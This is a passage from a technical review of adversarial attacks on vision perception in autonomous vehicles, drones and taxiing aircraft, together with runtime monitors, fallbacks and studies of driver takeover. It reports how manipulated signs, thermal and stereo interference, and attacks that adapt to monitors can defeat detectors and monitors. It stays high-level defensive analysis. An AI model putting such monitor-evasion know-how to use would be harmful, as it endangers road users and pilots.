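Both sets of results may overstate the models' robustness, because Chen, Wang and colleagues tested their retrained models on existing manipulated frames, whereas an adaptive attacker would have designed new ones for each defended model. The results may also overstate the consequences of the remaining error, because they scored each frame separately, without a planner or brakes that might have tolerated it.

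### Detecting interference with the cameras

Some newer systems have no separate lane lines or distances to check. These end-to-end driving agents are neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a planned path or steering and braking commands. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such agents, TransFuser and InterFuser, on a busy 1.1-kilometre route in a simulator. The attacker had no access to the agents and could affect only the camera images, through blur, electromagnetic interference or false objects.

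The driving score is the percentage of the route the agent completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.7 for running a red light and 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. An agent that finishes the route but commits each of these offences once scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 42. Continuous blur lowered TransFuser's score from 100 to 0.1 and InterFuser's from 74 to 1.5. The scores fell even though sensors of other types were working, which is a reason to doubt that combining sensors inside one network gives the same protection as a second channel.

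InterFuser, which has a safety controller that restricts the agent's commands, coped better with false objects than TransFuser. When false objects appeared in every frame, InterFuser scored 50 to 70 and TransFuser scored 5 to 23. The controller also made InterFuser so cautious that, without an attack, it ran out of time after 74 percent of the route. Under some attacks it finished the route and scored 100, but such improvements are probably chance because the scores appear to come from one run per setting.

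Sahu and colleagues then built a detector that compares the overlapping views of three cameras with each other, and each frame with the one before. On 4,450 test samples, it identified every manipulated frame and raised no false alarms. An older method that only checked for unusual images detected blur perfectly, but did no better than chance on false objects.

The perfect score came from a test with the same three types of attack the detector had been trained on, and the attacker did not know about the detector. It raised no false alarms on the test's 1,780 normal samples, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 600, which would mean two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second. Sahu and colleagues also did not connect the detector to the driving agents, so their closed-loop runs did not include it. They suggest switching to a safe backup controller when it detects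 an attack, but leave this for future work.

### Camera-guided taxiing

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network, is the aviation counterpart to OpenPilot in this research. It uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft on the ground. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports over 4,000 simulated runs in varying daylight and weather, with no attacker or monitor. The aircraft reached the centreline as required in 55 percent of the runs and left the runway in 9 percent.

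Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, added a check based on rules extracted from the network. If an image fails the check, the system takes another one, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts or enters a safe state. Of 11,108 test images, 82.1 percent passed. Their mathematical model gives every new image the same chance of passing, so the probability of three failures in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6 percent. Real images taken moments apart are not independent, so if one passes the check despite a manipulated marking, the next ones probably will too. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes an unchanging distribution of images, which excludes an attacker.

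Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone tested a complete fallback in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. They trained a network like TaxiNet on 40,000 images from clear mornings and then simulated taxiing at other times of day and in rain and snow. The monitor measures how badly a second network, trained on the same images, reconstructs the current frame. If the error is too large, the aircraft brakes to a stop.

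They set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, using 100 calibration runs. From each run they took only one frame, the first in which the position or heading error exceeded a fixed limit. An alarm by that moment is early enough for the fallback to work, so the guarantee covers the whole run. When perception fails, the probability of a missed alarm is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + d$$

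where $\delta$ is the chosen tolerance, $n$ is the number of calibration runs in which perception failed, and $d$ measures how much the failures in operation differ from those in calibration, from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). With $\delta = 0.05$, $n = 49$ and unchanged conditions, the bound is 7 percent.

In 900 test runs, missed alarms stayed within the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even when the bound was only 5 percent. With a bound of 10 percent, no aircraft left the runway. In more than 80 percent of the runs in which the fallback started, the aircraft would have failed without it. These are good results for a monitor calibrated on so few runs, but the weather in the test came from the same distribution as in calibration. A manipulated image could cause a failure unlike any in the calibration data, in which case $d$ could approach 1 and the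 bound would no longer guarantee anything.

A monitor can also be trained to recognize images that lead to an accident. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) calculates the starting positions from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway and trains a detector on the corresponding images. The detector learned, for example, that a view that leads to failure by day can be safe at night, when the runway lights help TaxiNet. A monitor that flags only unfamiliar images would not make this distinction.

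*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) connects a failure detector of this kind to a fallback that slows the aircraft and uses a rough position from another source, such as GPS. This reduced the share of starting states that led to failure from 25.8 to 14.8 percent. However, the detector did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which confused TaxiNet and were absent from the detector's training data, though they weren't designed to deceive the system.

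All of these taxiing monitors were tested on weather, lighting or unfamiliar runways, not on deliberate manipulation. *GUARDIAN* (2026) includes an attacker who alters the images within a fixed limit. Its safety filter runs at every step, not only when a confidence score is low. It calculates a set of states the aircraft might be in and, if necessary, corrects the steering command to keep the aircraft on the runway. In the published example, an aircraft starting from the same position left the runway without the filter and stayed on it with the filter. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, but the images measured only 8 by 16 pixels.

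## Physical tests on sensors and production vehicles

On a real road, the camera views a manipulation in changing light and from a moving vehicle, which can make the manipulation ineffective. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues found that earlier manipulations of distance estimates worked on digital images but performed poorly as physical objects. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which manipulations hid objects from a detector more than 70 percent of the time, yet could fail to change the car's behaviour once tracking, planning and control were running.

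*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks on vehicle vision and distinguishes those on the training data, the model and the model's input. The tests in this section concern attacks on the input, most of them physical.

### Traffic signs and production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years against three published methods of hiding traffic signs. They used two versions of each method on stop signs and 25 mph signs. One car recognised both signs and the other three recognised only one each, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The team ran each combination three times. In 28 of the 30, the car displayed the right sign every time.

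The methods therefore succeeded in 6.7 percent of cases, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers, which tested them on academic models unknown to the attacker. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which missed the sign in all three runs. One of the two methods that worked had succeeded less than 20 percent of the time on academic models, while the method with the best published record, 89.8 percent, failed on all four cars. Tests on academic models were a poor guide to which method would work on a real car. Two methods worked reliably on one car and none worked on the other three, so the 6.7 percent is not the risk for a typical driver.

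Wang and colleagues suspect that memory explains much of the gap. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. A car with such a memory needs to recognise a sign only once on the way towards it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attacker succeeds at each with probability $x$, then

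$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden}) = x^m \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the real sign stays hidden 3 percent of the time and the false sign appears 97 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a version of the first formula to measurements of stop signs on academic models, with these results:

| Year of the method | Attacker knows the model: frames in which it missed the sign | Estimated chance that the sign stays hidden | Attacker does not know the model: frames in which it missed the sign | Estimated chance that the sign stays hidden |
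|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The estimates for an attacker who does not know the model are close to the low success rate on the production cars. But memory can't fully explain that rate, because the one car without it resisted all six attempts to hide a stop sign, while the car that failed did have a memory for stop signs. The formula also treats the moments as independent, although successive views of one sign are not. On the production cars, every combination worked either in all three runs or in none, so the outcome seems to depend more on the car than on chance.

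The cars drove at only 5 mph for safety. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a car at 30 mph would have a sixth as many chances to recognise the sign, so the production cars might do worse at normal speeds. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons.

False signs have worked much better, as the formula predicts. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests of sign recognition in production cars from two brands, with ten runs per scenario and the car's memory cleared between runs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97 percent of the runs.

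Both studies measured only what appeared on the car's display, and neither recorded a confidence score or a warning. A hidden stop sign is a silent failure because the display looks the same as on a road without a sign. A map that lists the stop sign could reveal the conflict, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested combine the camera with a map or any other source for sign recognition.

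### Camera and lidar together

A camera and a lidar share fewer weaknesses than two cameras do, so the combination should be harder to mislead. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) were the first to test whether one physical object could go undetected by both. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the software that combines the two sensors' data.

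With a lidar mounted on a real vehicle, the software missed the adversarial object in 107 of 108 frames. Both sensors were tested together only in a miniature scene, where the object went undetected at 85 to 90 percent of 20 positions. Crashes occurred only in simulation. A simulated car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, hit the object in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary object of the same type. The study showed that one object can cause a common-cause failure in two types of sensor, but it did not show that a full-size car would crash into the object.

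In these tests the sensors did not disagree, so a cross-check between them would not have raised a warning. Cao and colleagues measured whether the software detected the object, not whether it issued a warning. They considered emergency braking with a separate radar or ultrasonic sensor as a backup but doubted it would be enough, citing a study in which emergency braking systems in popular cars failed to prevent 60 percent of crashes. In simulated driving, independent braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance, but its simulated sensor always worked perfectly.

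Later research extended the result to other designs. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that Hallyburton and colleagues showed in 2022 that false lidar readings could mislead all eight perception algorithms they tested, and that another team published a physical attack on combined sensors in 2024. Gupta and Passerone add that five of the eight algorithms combined lidar with a camera, in three ways, and that the false readings were consistent with the camera image. A check for conflicts between the sensors would probably have missed them.

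*Agent-OBJ* (2026) still describes combined sensors as harder to mislead than a single sensor, but reports objects that affect both camera-only and camera-lidar detectors from different viewpoints. The attacker needed to see only the detectors' confidence scores. A manufacturer can make the attack harder by keeping the scores inside the vehicle, although an attacker who buys the same vehicle model may still be able to read them.

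### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras detect heat rather than visible light, so they could reveal a pedestrian whom an ordinary camera misses at night or in fog. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, security conference paper, February 2026) tested three thermal cameras outdoors. The attacker knew how the cameras process images but had no access to the vehicle or its detection models. The table shows the results at 40 km/h, and the ranges cover three detection models.

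| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False obstacle detected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93–100% | at least 92% |
| Second | 100% | at least 55% |
| Third | 43–78% | at least 84% |

Without manipulation, the models detected a crossing pedestrian at least 96 percent of the time. Daylight had little effect on how often the models missed pedestrians, but it made false obstacles harder to create, and on one camera the success rate fell from 90 to 73 percent. Vehicle movement affected another kind of false obstacle much more. At night, its success rate was 61 to 100 percent with a stationary camera, but 24 to 76 percent at 2.5 km/h.

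Some false obstacles remained in the image for minutes after the attack ended. A monitor that only requires an obstacle to appear in several frames would accept them. A movement check might work better, because these obstacles stay in the same place in the image, whereas a real pedestrian grows larger as the car approaches.

Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues also tested two networks that combine thermal and visible images. They added the thermal effects to recorded thermal images and left the visible images unchanged, so the visible camera still showed the true scene. Both networks had originally scored at least 0.94 out of 1 for pedestrian detection. In the strongest test, the score fell by 0.80 in one network and by 0.31 in the other. The second network, which gives priority to thermal data when it predicts that the visible image will be poor, was more vulnerable to false pedestrians, with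 an attack success rate of up to 98 percent. The two sensors disagreed in this test, but neither network had a separate monitor to compare them.

The proposed defences change the camera's image processing. In outdoor tests, one restored detection of a stationary pedestrian to between 96 and 100 percent, and the other two removed the false obstacles completely. All three hardly affected ordinary images. However, the tests used the same kinds of manipulation that the defences were designed against, so an attacker who adapts to the defences might do better. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of this field, separates manipulations of the camera's processing from those that change how a person or object looks to a thermal camera. Better processing helps against the first kind, but defending against the second requires a detector that can handle a plausible but false heat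 outline.

The outdoor tests recorded images and ran the detection models on them. They show which objects the models would have missed or falsely detected, but they include no confidence scores, alerts or vehicle responses.

### Stereo cameras

A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions and finds the same point in both. The more the point shifts between the images, the closer it is. The two images produce one distance estimate rather than two, so an error in either image can distort it. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) confirms this with a commercial stereo camera, which reported a wrong distance when only one view was affected. Countermeasures reduced the error in daylight but left 30 to 45 percent of it. At night, one of them made the error slightly larger, and another changed the reported distance by almost 8 percent even without an attack.

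*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) tested two commercial stereo cameras, five methods of calculating distance from stereo images and a model that also uses lidar. On one of the cameras, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, a half-second false reading triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving program. The team also reproduced the effect in simulation at up to 40 km/h.

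The braking test is one of the few in which a complete system responded. It triggered a needless fallback, similar in effect to an underconfidence attack. The emergency braking worked as designed, but on a false distance. Half a second is ten frames at twenty frames per second, so a rule that waits for five frames to agree would not have prevented the braking. The opposite error, which makes a car brake too late, is more dangerous.

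Existing defences did not work, so Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues propose detecting and suppressing false distances with the similarity scores that stereo software already calculates. These scores rate how well a point in one image matches a point in the other, so the defence is in effect a confidence check on each match. It adds little computation because the scores already exist, but like any confidence check, it needs to be tested against an attacker who tries to keep the scores normal. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the same errors can occur without an attacker, so the check would be useful even if nobody attacked a car this way.

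*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) reports that physical manipulations worked on real stereo images in varied light and weather and from different viewpoints, and that they caused a complete perception system to miss obstacles.

### Drones and aircraft

Flight tests have mostly involved small commercial drones. In *DoubleStar* (2021), a flying drone detected an obstacle that did not exist, warned the pilot and stopped while the pilot was still pushing the control forward. In a mode that steers around obstacles, the drone left its path. The effect occurred in rain, snow and wind, but its range was much shorter by day than at night. Strong light, higher speed and higher altitude weakened it. The drone flew at walking pace in these tests, 2 to 3 metres above the ground.

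This is one of the few studies that recorded a warning. The warning accompanied a wrong output and misinformed the pilot, while the fallback prevented the pilot from correcting it. Hovering is at least a fairly safe response for a drone.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tricked three consumer drones that follow a person into flying too close, without access to the drones' software. Only one of the objects they made worked on these drones. Two small models crashed in six and eight of their ten flights. A more advanced model was supposed to stay 12 metres away. It never crashed, but it came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three. Xie and colleagues suspect that this model checks whether its tracking is plausible, which would make it a rare example of a working safeguard in a commercial product, but they couldn't confirm this.

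They also tested two published monitors on video. Both raise an alarm if the tracked object behaves inconsistently, and the adaptive attacker accounted for this.

| What the camera saw | Alarm rate of first monitor | Alarm rate of second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| A harmless object of the same type | No figure | 66.3% |
| Manipulation that ignores the monitor | 60.7% | 88.8% |
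| Manipulation by an adaptive attacker | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The first monitor missed almost every manipulation by the adaptive attacker. The second still raised an alarm about half the time, but it raised one even more often for a harmless object, so a drone that landed at every alarm would be of little use. A third monitor, tested in a simulator, missed the attack at every threshold, even those so strict that normal flight triggered an alarm.

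*Banshee* (2026) reports that an attacker made an industrial drone follow the wrong target in 60 percent of flight trials without any knowledge of the drone's software. Environmental noise made the attack harder in flight than in the laboratory.

Camera-based landing has received much less attention. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) studied a drone landing on a moving vehicle. An attacker who could change both the images and other sensor data made the mission fail without triggering the anomaly detector. The attack was tested only in simulation. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) used a flight simulator to search for conditions under which a fixed-wing aircraft's landing system would break its safety requirements, but did not include an attacker. *LARD 2.0* (2026)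 describes recent work on camera-based landing, including flight tests, calibrated uncertainty and runtime monitors, but mentions no tests with manipulated scenes.

There seems to be no published flight test of a fixed-wing aircraft's camera-based landing system under attack. Even for small drones, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) found no standard benchmarks that include physical attacks. The drone results are weak evidence about aircraft, which fly faster and higher and usually have other navigation instruments. Some of those differences would hinder an attacker, but tests are needed to determine how much.

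### Small samples, undisclosed software and updates

Three failed runs are weak evidence that a manipulation doesn't work, since one that works half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. A drone that crashed in a quarter of manipulated flights would still have a 6 percent chance of completing ten without a crash. The difference between six and eight crashes in ten flights could easily be chance. Large numbers of frames can also mislead. The 108 lidar frames in Cao and colleagues' test show one object, so they are far from 108 independent trials.

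Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands. The team tested only one model from each of four of those brands, and a brand's other models may use different cameras and software.

Wang and colleagues also agreed not to reveal which car was which, as part of disclosing the problem to the manufacturers. This protects drivers but prevents other researchers from repeating the test. For example, the 2022 method's developers had reported success on one unnamed vehicle, but Wang and colleagues could not make it work on any of their four. The code was not public, so they had to rebuild all three methods, but their versions performed about as well as the originals, or better, on academic models. The remaining possible explanations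 for the failure include a different car, a different camera or a software update, and nobody outside the companies can tell which is right.

A software update may since have fixed the car that missed the stop signs, or made another car vulnerable. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a manufacturer relying on it would have to repeat the test after each update that affects perception.

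Because the software is closed, outside researchers also cannot see the confidence score. When a production car fails to display a stop sign, its detector may have found no sign at all, or it may have found one with a score just below the threshold. A lower threshold or a request for the driver's attention could help in the second case, but not in the first, where the score gives the car nothing to act on. Outside researchers cannot tell the two cases apart because the display is blank in both. A manufacturer could distinguish them by recording scores, alerts and fallbacks during the same tests.

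## Studies of people taking over without a warning

A car that misses a manipulated stop sign shows its driver the same display as on a road without one. The driver then has to notice the mistake and correct it without a takeover request. This prevents an accident only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

where $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time the driver needs to notice the failure, $t_{\text{act}}$ is the time needed to decide and act, and $t_{\text{available}}$ is the time left before any response comes too late. A loud takeover request makes the first of these very short. Without one, a driver who is looking elsewhere may use up all the available time before noticing anything.

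Even a driver who notices a problem at once can be too late. For example, a manipulated road patch made OpenPilot leave its lane faster than most drivers could react.

### Takeovers with a request

Most experiments have studied announced handovers, as Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Awareness to Intent*. Drivers usually respond to a request within a few seconds, but some take much longer. The time allowed also varies. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study, drivers who might be reading a text on a side screen had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. Participants in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* had 30 seconds, because they lay in a seat reclined to 45 degrees and some were allowed to sleep. The seat moved upright when the request began, and the car stopped if nobody took over. At 130 km/h, a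 car covers about 290 metres in eight seconds and more than a kilometre in 30.

A takeover time is hard to interpret without knowing how much time the driver was given. Someone with 30 seconds can look around before taking the wheel, so a slow takeover may simply be a careful one. A driver who pushes a button within eight seconds may not yet know what the traffic is doing.

Published averages can also leave out the worst cases. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers had to avoid another vehicle after a request to take over. If a participant crashed, the researchers ended the experiment and deleted the data. Averages from such data describe only the drivers who avoided the obstacle and cannot be used to estimate how often a handover fails.

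A second task makes a takeover harder, mainly when it occupies the eyes or hands needed for driving. In *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) note that reading occupies the eyes, eating occupies the hands, and texting occupies both. Experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane using only peripheral vision, but they are then slow to respond when the vehicle ahead brakes. Drivers also sometimes look toward a motorcycle in plain view, fail to notice it, and pull out in front of it.

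### When the automation switches off

When automation switches off without a warning, the share of drivers who can stay in their lane depends heavily on how fast the car drifts. A car 0.74 metres from leaving its lane leaves it in 3.7 seconds if it drifts at 0.2 metres per second, but in 0.74 seconds at 1 metre per second. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds would succeed in the first case and fail in the second. A failure rate measured in one set-up may therefore not hold in another.

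Most earlier experiments had tested only a few scenarios. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* classifies failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Its experiment covered a wide range of these times, with and without an additional mental task, and the paper uses the results to simulate the outcomes of other failures.

Wang, He and colleagues cite two of the earlier experiments. Louw and colleagues found that drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and left their lane more often. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later after a silent failure than when they were driving manually. The comparison with manual driving separates the effect of the automation from the difficulty of the hazard.

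Unlike automation that switches off, automation acting on a manipulated input keeps steering, possibly in the wrong direction, and the driver may have to work against it.

### Hazards that the car missed

Wang, He and colleagues tested 48 drivers in a moving simulator with a realistic cabin. All had held a licence for at least two years and knew driver-assistance systems. During one drive through a simulated city, the automation missed six hazards and gave no warning. Three were visible from a distance, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Each hazard, or a clue to it, was in view for 8 to 15 seconds.

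The drivers took over before the collision in 186 of 218 recorded events, or about 85 percent. However, six failures for each of 48 drivers should give 288 events, which leaves 70 unaccounted for. The success rate would be 65 percent if the drivers took over in time in none of those 70 events, and 89 percent if they did so in all of them.

A takeover counted as a success if the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than a tenth of its travel. The simulation then skipped the rest of the event, so the results don't show whether the car would have stopped in time. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before the car would have crashed. They had about one second more for visible hazards than for hidden ones, which suggests averages of roughly 1.6 and 0.6 seconds. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop. With 0.6 seconds left,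 it is 8 metres from the obstacle and would hit it at about 28 km/h, even if the brakes worked instantly. Some of the takeovers counted as successes would therefore probably have ended in a crash unless the driver steered clear.

The odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 40). A driver with a 95 percent chance of taking over by day would therefore have about a 56 percent chance at night. Drivers also had 0.6 seconds less time left at night. The odds of a takeover were about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones.

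The experiment tested displays projected onto the view of the road. One group of drivers saw a box around each object the car had detected, a second saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth had no display. Drivers could notice a failure if a pedestrian had no box or if the planned path ran through the pedestrian.

The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.6 points on a scale up to 7. Drivers who rated their awareness higher took over more often, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that each display slightly increased takeovers by raising awareness. But the displays had no significant effect on takeovers in a direct comparison. Drivers also rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted in time, so a successful takeover may have raised their rating rather than resulted from greater awareness.

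Showing the planned path raised trust by 16 points, and the combined display raised it by 21, on a scale where ratings ran from 0 to 91. Higher trust is a doubtful benefit when the system is failing. The test conditions also favoured the displays, because they showed the car's errors accurately and each error was an omission or a visibly wrong path. If a manipulated input made the car report a false object, the display would draw a neat box around it. The researchers left the confidence score off the display to avoid overloading drivers, but after an overconfidence attack the score would have looked normal anyway.

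### A motorcyclist in the car's path

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how the steering wheel affects a takeover. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h. They could steer but not brake. In each of eight automated drives, the car steered into the path of a motorcyclist it had failed to detect.

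Each participant used two kinds of steering, four times each. With shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time, and the driver could feel the automation's steering input. With traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough, then gave up control and gradually took it back once the driver let go.

Drivers responded later under traded control than under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and had to use more force. Their minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist was also shorter, by 0.35 standard deviations, but this difference is small and only just significant (p = 0.03). Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the study counted a response under shared control when the driver began to work against the automation, but under traded control only when the driver took over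 completely.

Participants who reacted later felt that they had more control. George and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like being in control than an early, small one. Drivers' impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether they can supervise a car safely. Participants also felt highly responsible with both kinds of steering, although one kind left them less time to act.

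### Drivers who expect a failure

Participants in both experiments knew that the automation could fail. Wang, He and colleagues gave each driver a practice failure first, and George and colleagues told participants that the system might detect objects falsely and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely. The motorcyclist appeared in every automated drive, so a failure occurred about once every 100 seconds. Someone who drives an hour a day and meets one silent failure a year would drive 365 hours between failures.

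This probably makes the results too favourable, because people who have just seen several failures watch for the next one and learn with practice how to respond. Simulators can also make results less favourable, because nobody gets hurt and some participants take more risks than they would on a road. The second effect seems weaker here, since the participants knew their task was to catch failures. Most participants were young adults, and older drivers might respond differently.

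A more realistic experiment would give each participant a long, uneventful drive and then one unexpected failure. But each person would then provide only one result, so researchers would need about 200 participants to measure a success rate of 85 percent to within 5 percentage points. Tests with a simulated driver, like the OpenPilot tests, don't need participants, but they also don't include drivers looking away from the road.

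### Whether people notice a manipulated scene

A driver who recognises a manipulated sign or road surface could take over before the car makes a mistake. Three studies tested whether people would, but each measured noticing differently.

In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) surveyed 100 car owners online. Participants rated still images of a stop sign and a road, with and without manipulation. They could see the difference and gave the manipulated images lower ratings, but they tended to agree that a car's AI would cope with the manipulated scenes, especially the road.

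Each participant then watched one of two 11-second videos of a simulated car. In the first, the car left its lane on a manipulated road and hit a truck. Of the 43 people who watched it, 28 blamed a problem with the AI, and several thought the patch on the road was ice. In the second, the car failed to recognise a manipulated stop sign and overshot it. Of the 57 people who watched it, 54 said the car or the AI had stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned tampering. Neither group thought an attack was a likely cause.

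Mistaking the patch for ice isn't necessarily dangerous, because a driver who expects ice might take over anyway. The answers about the stop sign are more worrying because most viewers missed the failure itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that viewers saw nothing wrong because human drivers so often overshoot stop signs.

The team that designed the road patch also surveyed 100 people, asking whether they would take over as the patch approached. Even with the most visible version, fewer than 25 percent decided to take over before it began to affect the car. With the two fainter versions, fewer than 15 percent had decided to by 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, about the same as for a harmless patch. Asking people whether they would take over comes closer to measuring safety than asking what they see, but a sensible driver may notice a dirty patch and still see no reason to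 intervene.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) showed driving videos to 60 people and asked them to press a key when something seemed abnormal. The viewers believed the study was about weather. They did not report the manipulation in 80 percent of the manipulated clear-day videos and 85 percent of the manipulated wet-road videos.

On a clear day, viewers reported something abnormal in 14 percent of the unmanipulated videos and 20 percent of the manipulated ones. With 60 people, that difference could easily be chance, and many of the reports about manipulated videos may have been reactions to something else. The videos showed a car moving at about 10 km/h or less on an empty road. The simulator's own autopilot drove the car, so viewers probably saw no swerve that could have alerted them.

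| Study | What people saw | What counted as noticing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, still images | Normal and manipulated scenes | A lower rating for the manipulated image | People could tell them apart |
| Zhang and colleagues, stop-sign video | A car overshooting a manipulated sign | Mentioning tampering with the sign | 3 of 57 |
| Road patch survey | A manipulated road ahead | Deciding to take over | Fewer than 25% |
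| *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, clear day | A drive past a manipulated road surface | Pressing a key | 20%, against 14% without a manipulation |

People did best when they could study a still image and a question directed their attention to the sign or the lane lines, but a driver has neither advantage. None of the three studies measured how quickly people intervene once the car starts to drive incorrectly, which is the most useful response to measure.

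Zhang and colleagues also asked what information the car should give. Of the 43 people who saw the crash, 34 wanted an alert, but a car cannot give one if it has not detected the problem. In the stop-sign group, 20 of 57 wanted the car to point out the sign. That could help even in a silent failure, but only if the driver is watching both the road and the display. A driver who sees a stop sign ahead but none on the display has a reason to brake.

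### Pilots and remote operators

These results carry over only partly to pilots, who have more training and other instruments. Pilots also have less time to notice an error as they near the runway. The runway monitor by Dario and colleagues covers an approach cone from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles out. An aircraft at 250 km/h is about 80 seconds from the runway at the far limit, which might be plenty of time to notice a small position error, but only two seconds from it at the near limit. In fog, the pilot may not see the runway and can only compare the vision system with other instruments.

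George and colleagues argue that aviation shares the problems of partly automated driving: people become complacent, feel less in control and are unsure who is responsible. Their participants were car drivers, so the experiment does not show how large these problems are among pilots.

A remote operator may not be watching when a failure happens. Suppose one operator supervises ten vehicles and looks at each for six seconds a minute. If a vehicle makes an error that lasts three seconds, the operator has at most a 15 percent chance of seeing any of it. An operator who looks only when a vehicle sends a request for help would see none of it, because a vehicle that reports high confidence sends no request. George and colleagues suggest that organisations could use experiments like theirs to assess remote operators. Such tests should include failures in which no vehicle sends a request.

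### Needless requests

Raising the confidence threshold gives warning of some failures that would otherwise be silent, but it also produces more needless takeover requests. If a car needs its driver once every 20,000 kilometres and makes a needless request once every 1,000 kilometres, only one request in 21 is justified. After 20 needless requests, a driver may well respond more slowly to the next one.

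Some evidence suggests that errors reduce trust. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted a machine less after every mistake it made. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' own study also trusted AI less after watching the crash video. But lower trust does not necessarily slow responses, and none of this evidence measures how takeover times change after many needless requests.

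Distrust can help with silent failures. One of George and colleagues' participants felt more responsible because the system was new and seemed untrustworthy. In the experiment by Wang, He and colleagues, however, drivers took over far less often at night, even though they trusted the system less and their muscles were more often tensed for action. They also rated their awareness lower at night, although the paper's discussion describes it as higher.

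Besides causing needless stops, an underconfidence attack could therefore lead drivers to ignore takeover requests or switch the monitor off. A driver who ignores requests because most are false gets little protection from the monitor, even when it detects a real failure in time.

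## Investigations and accidents in service

Glare, fog, a power cut, ice and faulty sensors caused the incidents in this section, and none was an attack on a perception model. A monitor can make both kinds of error without an attacker. It can miss a real failure, as Tesla's seems to have done, or request help in a scene the car could have handled, as happened with Waymo's driverless taxis. Real incidents include factors that most tests leave out, such as drivers who did not expect a failure and traffic that has to get past a stopped car, but they can't show how often deliberate manipulation would succeed.

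### Tesla's visibility monitor

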